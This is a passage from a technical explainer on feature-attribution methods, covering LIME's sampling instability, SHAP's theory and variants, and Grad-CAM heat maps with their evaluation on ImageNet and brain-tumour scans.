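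The disagreement between runs was much worse for a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, where LIME had 600 candidate features. Zhou and colleagues compared the five-feature lists from 20 runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of five that share only two features have an index of 0.25. The average was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another.

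Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that with a narrow kernel the weighting makes LIME's sampling noise worse, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected it to make LIME fairly robust to that noise. Tan, Tian and Li define the squared distance as the number of patches switched off and set σ to 0.25, which they give as LIME's default for images. In an image with 20 patches, a copy with one patch off then has a weight of e^(−16), or about one ten-millionth. Only about 2 in 100,000 random copies have at most one patch off, and the rest have even smaller weights.

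The copies therefore have almost no influence on the fit. LIME's software also penalises large coefficients, and this penalty dominates the fit, pushing the coefficients towards zero. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, Tan and colleagues found a Jaccard index of about 0.4 for the top 20 patches, even with more than 2,000 copies. The surrogate accounted for almost none of the variation in the model's output.

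Their diagnosis does not apply equally to text, although the default width is also 0.25, because the effect of a width depends on how distance is measured. For text, LIME measures distance by the angle between two lists of ones and zeros. Under Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, a text with half its words deleted still has a weight of 0.50, and the penalty makes little difference.

To fix this, Tan and colleagues build closeness into the sampling. They leave each patch on with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)), the same p as in the sickness example, and weight all copies equally. With enough copies this gives the same answer as LIME, and in their tests it was stable after 200 to 400. That result is less impressive at a σ of 0.25, where the formula switches off a given patch about once in nine million draws. A few hundred copies would nearly all be the original photograph, so agreement between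 runs would be very weak evidence for the method. The method also needed fewer copies than LIME at larger values of σ, which is better evidence.

Zhou and colleagues propose S-LIME, which determines how many copies to draw. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time and, at each step, tests whether the best candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up that a fresh sample would probably rank them the same way. If the test statistic is only half as large as it needs to be, S-LIME draws about four times as many copies and starts again. For the two sepsis patients, it raised the Jaccard index of the five-feature lists to 1.0 and 0.78, using up to 100,000 copies instead of 1,000.

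Using more copies removes the sampling noise but not the other problems. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may be unsuitable for a recurrent network, even if its coefficients are stable. The sickness example has no sampling noise, yet the sign still depends on σ.

### What a linear surrogate cannot express

Some causes don't correspond to any component that LIME can switch on or off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Turning one patch grey leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so the output may barely change and every patch may get a coefficient near zero. The explanation would then leave out the colour, even though the surrogate could have a very small error, since it would correctly predict that switching patches off makes little difference.

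In other cases the components are suitable but a line does not fit the model, even near the instance. In the sickness model, for example, the effect of fever depends on cough. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, then either showing the result to the user or using it to choose another kind of surrogate. This would help with the sickness model, but not with the sepia photograph. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the surrogate's prediction for the instance itself generally has some error even when the model is linear, because the on/off ranges discard information.

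The altered copies can also be unrealistic. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores how features depend on one another, which can make explanations inconsistent. In a table of patient data, for example, LIME may combine an adult's height with a toddler's weight. The surrogate then partly describes how the model behaves on patients who could not exist.

### Newer versions and current advice

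*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly 50 modified versions of LIME, several of which are designed to make it more stable. DLIME uses real training examples similar to the instance instead of randomly altered copies, so repeated runs agree, but it needs access to the training data and works less well when few examples are nearby. BayLIME can combine the samples with prior beliefs about the features. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit.

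It is hard to say which version of LIME is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of them, and many papers compare a new version only with the original. They recommend choosing a version to suit the type of data, and call for a standard set of tests. According to *ABLE* (2025), an explanation should stay much the same under a new random seed or a tiny change to the input, and the surrogate should match the model near the instance. The sickness explanation at a σ of 2 meets only the first requirement, since its coefficients never vary but it scores the patient at 3.53 instead of 2.

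Other recent work uses nonlinear surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) presents HF-LIME, which samples from a small region around the instance and fits a surrogate that can curve. HF-LIME had a lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier in the study. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses tree-based surrogates, which can also follow a curved boundary. A tree could reproduce the sickness table exactly, with one branch for each combination of symptoms, but the user would then get a set of rules instead of a single score for fever.

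People still have to choose settings for any surrogate, and they may be tempted to keep the ones that give the most sensible-looking result. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, tested ten explanation methods, including LIME, and found that the settings had an important effect on faithfulness. They criticise researchers who choose settings by how understandable the highlighted features look. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends publishing the scores with the choices behind them, including how the method generated its altered inputs. For the patient with fever and cough, that would mean reporting that the −0.85 came from a σ of 1, and ideally that doubling σ changes it to +0.50.

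## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, has no kernel width to set. For the patient with fever and cough, whose sickness score is 2, it gives each symptom +1. To get this result, start from a healthy patient, reveal the symptoms one at a time, and record how much each one changes the score. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Fever's effect | Cough's effect | Total |
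|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | 2 |

In each order, the prediction starts at the healthy patient's 0 and ends at 2, so the effects in each row add up to 2, and so do the averages. A feature's average effect over all possible orders is its Shapley value.

Removing the fever gave −3 instead, which is the fever's effect on someone who already has a cough. The +1 is the fever's share of the 2-point difference between this patient and a healthy one. It is not a forecast of how much a fever will change a patient's score, because in this model that change is always +5 or −3.

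The shares also depend on the baseline. If we start from the average score of 3 instead, with all four combinations of symptoms equally common, revealing the fever first raises the expected score to 3.5, the average of 5 and 2. Revealing it second lowers the expected score from 3.5 to 2. The average of these two changes, +0.5 and −1.5, is −0.5. Each symptom now gets a share of −0.5, and the two shares add up to the drop from 3 to 2.

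### The formula

The number of orders grows very quickly, from 2 for two features to more than 3.6 million for ten. But a feature's effect depends only on which features came before it, not on their order, so the formula groups the orders by the set S of earlier features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. M is the number of features and |S| is the number in S. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, i comes first in a third of the orderings and last in another third, and each of the other two features is alone before i in a sixth.

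Lundberg and Lee use a story about three men who got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and together won $5, a dollar for each question the best of them got right. Each man's share is the average amount he adds to the winnings over all the orders in which the three could join the group. The best man adds $5 if he joins before the second-best and $1 if he joins after him, so his share is $3. The second-best man adds $4 if he joins before the best and nothing if he joins after him, so his share is $2. The third man adds nothing in any order, so he gets nothing.

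### The uniqueness theorem

There are many other ways to divide $5 among three men. Lundberg and Lee argue for this one by considering every explanation of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is not, and φ₀ is the baseline output. LIME's linear surrogate has this form. They then ask for three properties:

- Completeness, which they call local accuracy: the baseline output plus all the scores equals the model's output for the instance.
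- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the instance gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall.

Their theorem states that Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties. LIME's scores can lack these properties. In the sickness example with a σ of 1, they violate completeness because LIME's surrogate predicts 2.58 for the patient instead of 2.

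*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the theorem must be corrected by adding symmetry, which requires two features to get equal scores if they have the same effect in every combination. Without symmetry, the theorem also allows a rule that uses a single order for every model instead of averaging over all orders. For example, always revealing fever first would give +5 for fever and −3 for cough. This rule has all three of the original properties, but it does not produce Shapley values.

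Lundberg and Lee included symmetry among their assumptions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but dropped it as redundant in their 2017 paper. The theorem is easy to repair by restoring symmetry, because the economist Peyton Young proved a version with that assumption in 1985. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still stated the theorem without symmetry in July 2026.

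### What should replace an unknown feature?

A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the value function v as given. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to choose a replacement value. "No fever" is a natural replacement for a fever, but blood pressure has no equivalent because every living patient has some.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much this decision can matter. Their model has two inputs but uses only the first:

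f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average output is 0.5, and the output for the instance to explain, (1, 1), is 1.

SHAP can fill in an unknown feature with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features' values. This gives marginal, or interventional, Shapley values. It can instead use only values consistent with the known features, which gives conditional, or observational, Shapley values. For example, if x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1, and x₂ is known to be 1, the conditional method fills in 1 for x₁.

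| Known features | Expected output, filling in independently | Expected output, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditioning, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

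Both pairs add up to the 0.5 being explained. Both are correct Shapley values because the theorem gives one set of scores for each value function, and this example uses two.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional averages, which are hard to compute, so they suggested an approximation that assumes the features are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose algorithm, therefore estimates the version that fills in missing features independently of the known ones. When features are correlated, the algorithm can give different answers from the definition.

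### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing and colleagues defend the approximation and argue that the definition was wrong. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers used as a model's inputs. Changing one input leaves the others as they were, even if the corresponding characteristics always go together. To measure the effect of some inputs, one should therefore fix them and draw the others from the data regardless of the fixed values.

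They also compared the two approaches on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity, and found that independent filling came closer to the correct scores. This result adds little to their argument because they defined a feature's correct score as its weight times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what independent filling gives for a linear model.

The strange results conditioning can produce are better evidence against it. Sundararajan and Najmi built a linear model of diabetes progression from the records of 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditioning gave nonzero scores to the other seven too. An auditor checking that a model ignored a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that it didn't.

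Conditioning also works badly when few records match. If every value in a patient's record is unique, whichever feature comes first identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Averaged over all orderings, every feature then gets the same score, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Counting similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

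Other solutions involve fitting a second model to estimate the likely values of the unknown features, or what the first model would output without them. Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 review of Shapley algorithms, consider these more promising but warn that it is hard to measure how good the estimates are.

The main argument for conditioning is that a model can rely on information indirectly, through a correlated feature. A lender's model might ignore ethnicity but use a postcode that largely reveals it. Independent filling would give ethnicity a score of zero, while conditioning could expose the connection. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditioning still gave the index a high score because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as arm circumference. Whether that score is useful or misleading depends on what the user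 wants to know.

Independent filling, like LIME's sampling, can create impossible inputs. In the copy example, it can set x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, although the two never differ. A model trained on real data has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs for them may be close to arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues call the choice of filling method a "catch-22" because both options have serious faults.

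The three models x₁, x₂ and x₁ × x₂ give the same output whenever the two inputs match, as they always do in these data. Conditioning assigns 0.25 to each input for all three models. Independent filling assigns 0.5 and 0 for the first, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the third. An engineer would want to tell these models apart, because they would behave differently if one of the columns broke, but a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease may not care which copy the model used.

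Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) take a similar view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that neither approach is better in general, and find that one works better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. This seems right to me as a description of the two aims, but both methods still have practical faults.

The dispute is still open. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial and computes both versions for four prediction tasks based on US census data.

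Conditioning has a further drawback, which Kumar and colleagues demonstrate by adding a redundant feature. Suppose a hospital stores cough in two identical columns. With the average patient as the baseline, fever's score was −0.5. Now that two of the three columns reveal the cough, fever comes first in only a third of the orders, and its score becomes:

⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × (−1.5) = −0.83

Every patient's sickness score is the same as before, but fever looks much more important. With independent filling, a second column that the model ignored would score zero, and fever's score would stay at −0.5.

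Knowing what causes the features to vary together can settle some of these cases. In the copy example, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each feature gets a score of 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. For linear models, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) finds that when two features are correlated only through a common cause, the causal scores equal those from independent filling. But the causes are unknown in the vast majority of applications, according to Chen and colleagues in the 2022 review.

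Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare the instance with a single baseline that the user chooses. For a refused loan, the user could choose a baseline applicant of the same age, so that age gets a score of zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that only this method satisfies a somewhat longer list of properties, which they state for the model instead of for v. They concede that the user still has to justify the baseline and that sometimes no choice is compelling. Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the data gives the same result as independent filling.

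### Kernel SHAP

Computing Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set S of features. With M features there are 2^M sets, which is more than a billion when M is 30, and each v(S) may be an average over many runs of the model.

The simplest way to approximate Shapley values is to sample random feature orders. For each order, one switches the features from their baseline values to the instance's values one at a time and records how much the prediction changes, which gives one estimate of every feature's effect. Averaging across orders gives unbiased estimates, but halving their typical error takes four times as many orders.

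Kernel SHAP instead uses LIME's regression with different settings. It drops LIME's limit on the number of features and gives each altered copy the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where k is the number of features present in the copy and C(M, k) is the number of possible copies with k features present. With ten features, a copy with one feature present has a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy with nine. A copy with five has a weight of only 0.0014. LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the instance, but Shapley values count a feature's effect when it comes first as much as its effect when it comes last, so copies near the baseline matter just as much.

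If k is 0 or M, the weight is infinite. This forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the instance, which guarantees completeness.

It is easy to check that the regression gives Shapley values for two features. Let the baseline output be 0, let v₁ and v₂ be the outputs with one feature present, and let v₁₂ be the output with both. The scores must add up to v₁₂, and the two copies with one feature present have equal weights. The regression therefore minimises (v₁ − φ₁)² + (v₂ − φ₂)², which means splitting any discrepancy equally between the features:

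φ₁ = v₁ + (v₁₂ − v₁ − v₂) / 2 = [ v₁ + (v₁₂ − v₂) ] / 2

The last expression averages the first feature's effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second. In the sickness model, the discrepancy is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8, so each symptom gets 5 − 4 = 1.

LIME with a very wide kernel also gave each symptom +1, but its surrogate scored the patient at 4. Kernel SHAP's surrogate gives the correct scores of 2 for this patient and 0 for a healthy one, but it gives 1 for a patient with only one symptom, whose true score is 5. Completeness does not guarantee that the surrogate imitates the model well on other inputs, even ones close to the instance.

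Lundberg and Lee tested how many model runs the methods need, using one decision tree with ten features and another that used only 3 of 100 features. They repeated each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP was more accurate than sampling feature orders for the same number of runs, and LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values. In the 2016 version of the experiment, LIME reversed the direction of some effects in the ten-feature tree.

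Those tests explained a single input for each tree. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues compared more algorithms on three larger tree-based models. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled set of features with its complement was the most efficient for the models with 10 and 79 features. The best methods for the 280-feature model took more samples for the features whose effects varied most. Kernel SHAP is therefore a good general choice, but not always the fastest.

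### Shortcuts for particular models

For a linear model with independent filling, sampling is unnecessary because each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. This is the same calculation as in the body-temperature example, with the average as the baseline.

TreeSHAP quickly computes SHAP scores for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. A tree's output at a leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, depends only on the features tested along that path, so TreeSHAP can calculate what each leaf contributes to the scores without going through every set of features.

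TreeSHAP comes in two versions. Interventional TreeSHAP fills in unknown features with values from a set of baseline records, independently of the known features, and gives exact results for those records. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no baseline records. When it reaches a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. The path-dependent version's running time is proportional to the number of trees, times the leaves per tree, times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps.

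The path-dependent version only approximates conditioning. Kumar and colleagues note that it cannot give credit to a feature the trees never test. In the copy example, if a tree tests only x₁, then x₁ and its copy would get scores of 0.5 and 0, instead of the 0.25 each that true conditioning gives. Someone using this version to look for hidden stand-ins for ethnicity could easily miss them.

Deep SHAP, which is for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the credit for the difference back through the network. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small parts of the network and combines them layer by layer, which is much faster than running the whole network thousands of times.

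The combined scores are generally not the Shapley values of the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product x₁ × x₂ × x₃, using a baseline of 0 for every feature and an instance in which every feature is 1. By symmetry, each feature's Shapley value is ⅓. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, x₁ gets half the credit instead. Deep SHAP can therefore give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

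### Do people divide credit the same way?

Lundberg and Lee studied how people divide credit by recruiting participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Thirty people divided credit for the sickness score, and another 52 did so for the three men's winnings. In both cases, the most common answer was much closer to SHAP than to the other methods.

The comparison uses only the most common answer, which a method can match even if many people gave a different one. The sickness result also depends on starting from a healthy patient, since starting from an average patient would make both scores negative.

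A small test on handwritten digits comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee used several methods to choose which pixels to erase from an image of an 8 so that a neural network would classify it as a 3. Over 20 images, methods that estimated Shapley values more closely did better.

### Current advice

For tabular data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tree-based models. It recommends also discussing conditional values when the correlation between features is meaningful, for example when one column is calculated from another. For other models of tabular data, it describes Kernel SHAP and LIME as competitive.

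The survey also proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. For SHAP, the most important items are the exact output explained, the baseline records, the value function and, for sampling methods, the number of samples and random seeds. If the value function were not reported, a reader of the copy example could not tell whether a score of 0 for x₂ meant that the model ignored x₂ or that x₂ carried no information.

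One of the survey's worked examples is a report on a credit-risk model with 14 columns. According to that report, the scores are calculated exactly, using interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 baseline records. Income and debt-to-income ratio have a reported correlation of 0.71, so the method may understate their joint effect. Because the ratio is calculated from income, filling in the two values independently can pair an applicant's income with a ratio that does not fit it. Under the survey's own advice, the example report should also discuss conditional values.

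## What does a Grad-CAM heat map show?

A Grad-CAM heat map shows a rough estimate of which regions of an image raised a network's score for one class. Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, Grad-CAM needs access to a layer inside the network, but it is fast because it runs the network only once and then computes gradients back to that layer.

### How the network keeps track of position

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge, and the grid of its responses is a feature map. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps, so they can respond to more complex patterns, such as an ear or a wheel. Feature maps get coarser in later layers but keep the image's layout, so the top left of a feature map still corresponds to the top left of the image.

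In VGG-16, the network used in many of the original tests, the last convolutional layers produce maps of 14 × 14 cells. These feed into fully connected layers, where each output depends on every cell and no longer corresponds to a position in the image. People therefore usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, which represents the most complex patterns that can still be located in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were progressively worse at locating objects.

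### The calculation

Grad-CAM has five steps:

1. Choose a class c and compute its score yᶜ, before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

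The formulas for the weights and the heat map are:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value (or activation) in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, and the class is "cat". The first map responds to whiskers and has a weight of 2. The second responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −1.

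| Position | Whiskers | Floppy ears | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The heat map marks only the top left. The score can be any output that has a gradient, so the same calculation also works for captions and for answers to questions about a picture.

### CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

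CAM, the method that Grad-CAM extends, requires a network that averages each feature map into a single number (global average pooling) and then applies one linear layer. Leaving out a constant, the class score is:

yᶜ = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ ]

Here wₖ is the linear layer's weight for map k. The expression in square brackets is the CAM heat map, which divides the score exactly among the cells. In these networks, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every cell of map k, so averaging does not change it. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same picture as CAM, except that it drops negative values.

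The common network families ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet have this design. VGG-16 does not, so using CAM on it requires replacing its final layers and retraining. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the modified network misclassified 33.4% of images, compared with 30.4% for the original.

A 14 × 14 heat map can show that the score for "tiger cat" depended on the cat, but it is too coarse to show that the score depended on the stripes. Guided backpropagation, which computes a modified gradient for each pixel, picks out fine detail, but its pictures for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the heat map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture for the same class. The result is both detailed and specific to that class.

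Selvaraju and colleagues showed such pictures to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects in the original photograph each picture showed. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. Random guessing would give 50%, so even the better pictures were often unclear.

### How averaging can hide or invent evidence

In networks without global average pooling, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging can then lose important information. Here is a layer with a single feature map:

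| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by zero and the heat map is blank. But if the rest of the network is one linear layer, the top left adds 4 points to the score. The gradient of −1 at the bottom right cancels the gradient of 1 at the top left in the average, even though the activation at the bottom right is zero.

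Grad-CAM can also highlight a cell that has no effect on the score. Suppose the activation is 4 in both top cells, and the gradient is 1 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both top cells a value of 1, even though only the top left affects the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose skipping the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

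heat map = Σₖ (∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. HiResCAM gives the correct value of 4 in the first example, and it gives 4 and 0 for the top cells in the second.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is faithful for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the gradients are that layer's weights, so the cells of the HiResCAM map add up to the class score minus a constant. The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. They also report zero distance between HiResCAM's maps and the locations the model used on a set of photographs, but this follows from the proof and is not separate evidence.

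The second kind of error also occurs in trained networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG-16 that could not use the bottom of the image, by fixing at zero the weights that connected the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the rest of the network. Its top five guesses still included the right class for 87% of ImageNet test images. They made images with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part. Grad-CAM and similar methods highlighted much of the unusable part, although nothing there could affect the score.

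The same experiment shows that a cell corresponds only loosely to the pixels beneath it. Disconnecting 64% of the rows made only the bottom 24% of the image unusable, because the remaining cells also respond to pixels well below their own position. Even a method that scores every cell correctly therefore gives only approximate locations in the image.

### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects in ImageNet photographs, using a VGG-16 trained only on class labels. They kept every part of the heat map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. The localization error for the network's top guess was 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for a method based on the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues.

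These figures include images that the network misclassified, which were 30.38% of the total for VGG-16. Grad-CAM's box was wrong for about 38% of the images that VGG-16 classified correctly. This is a good result for a network trained without boxes.

The second test was a pointing game, in which a heat map scores a hit if its hottest point lies on the named object. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network's five most likely classes. If the object was absent from the image, they counted a hit when the map was too faint to pass a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and c-MWP, an earlier method that also traces a class score back through the network, scored 60.30%.

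Both tests measure whether the heat map highlights the object, not whether it highlights what the network used. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks and would therefore fail both tests. For this reason, Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with objects should never be used to measure whether an explanation is correct. In their experiments, Grad-CAM overlapped objects slightly better than HiResCAM did, even though HiResCAM was provably faithful for those networks.

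Selvaraju and colleagues tried a variation that supports this argument. Ignoring the signs of the gradients reduced the location error from 59.65% to 58.19% in a simpler version of the ImageNet test. But the signs show which features raise the score and which lower it, so a method can locate objects better while discarding information about the prediction.

The third test was meant to measure faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of an image at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting occlusion map with the Grad-CAM map. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254. Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.261, c-MWP 0.220, CAM 0.208 and guided backpropagation 0.168.

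A correlation of 1 would mean that both maps ranked the regions in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. Grad-CAM's correlation is 0.254, so one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.254² ≈ 0.065). Guided backpropagation's correlation is about two-thirds of Grad-CAM's even though its pictures barely depend on the class, so some of the agreement may come from marking objects instead of background.

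Occlusion is also an imperfect standard. It covers one patch at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Its results also depend on patch size. The test therefore supports the claim that Grad-CAM matched occlusion better than rival methods did, but is very weak evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful.

### What the heat map leaves out

A heat map has one number per location, so it cannot show which property of that location mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, and its heat maps highlighted people's faces and hair. The maps alone could not show whether the network was responding to the length of the hair, its colour or something else. One could test the effect of length by changing only that and running the network again.

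Evidence against the class disappears too. In the cat example, the floppy ears lowered the score at the bottom right, but the last step replaced the −4 with zero. At the top right, evidence for and against cancelled out, so the value was zero, the same as at the bottom left, where there was no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest making a second map with the signs of the gradients reversed, to highlight regions whose removal would raise the score. This map would show a 4 at the bottom right but still a zero at the top right.

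The colours also don't show how strong the evidence is, because the software usually rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still located the two animals. They present this as robustness, but it also means that Grad-CAM can produce a convincing map for a class that the network has almost ruled out.

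Grad-CAM summarises everything after the chosen layer with gradients, which describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose the later layers raise the score by 1 point as an activation goes from 0 to 1, and further increases have no effect. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both show nothing, even though removing the activation would lower the score by 1 point.

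Shapley values avoid this problem. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats each position in the last feature maps as a player and replaces missing positions with an average value. Completeness guarantees that at least one position gets a nonzero score whenever the output differs from the baseline. The method needs much more computation, since a single ordering of a 14 × 14 grid requires 196 evaluations. The result still doesn't show how the later layers combined the evidence.

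### Small targets in medical images

Grad-CAM is the most widely used method for explaining trained models in medical imaging, according to *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026). But a tumour can be smaller than one cell of the heat map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a network that was 97.9% accurate at classifying brain scans as healthy or as showing one of three tumour types. The network's last layer had an 8 × 8 grid of cells. The table shows how often each map's hottest point was inside the tumour, over 859 images.

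| Tumour type | Average share of image | Cells covered | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% | 55.7% |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Pituitary | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| All | 3.29% | 2.11 | 19.9% | 25.4% |

In everyday photographs, where objects filled an average of 44% of the image, Grad-CAM's hottest point was on the object 89% of the time. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target should cover at least four cells of the last layer's grid for that layer to locate it reliably. Their method adds a map from an earlier layer with a 30 × 30 grid and keeps more of the gradient's variation between cells. It raised the overall figure for tumours from 19.9% to 43.3%.

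The coarse grid cannot be the only cause of the misses, because gliomas cover almost as many cells as meningiomas but have a much lower hit rate. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may use swelling around gliomas, which lies outside the outlines in the data. If so, even a faithful map would miss the tumour. A low hit rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the map is wrong or the network relies on something other than the tumour.

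Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, show that heat maps can get better at locating a tumour without becoming more faithful to the model. They trained a ResNet-50 on 3,064 brain scans, with and without a penalty for heat maps that did not move with the image when it was flipped or cropped. The penalty raised the share of maps with their hottest point inside the tumour from 27.24% to 36.02%.

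They then measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the class probability, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test restores pixels in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. The average probability in the insertion test improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but in the deletion test it worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removed whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks.

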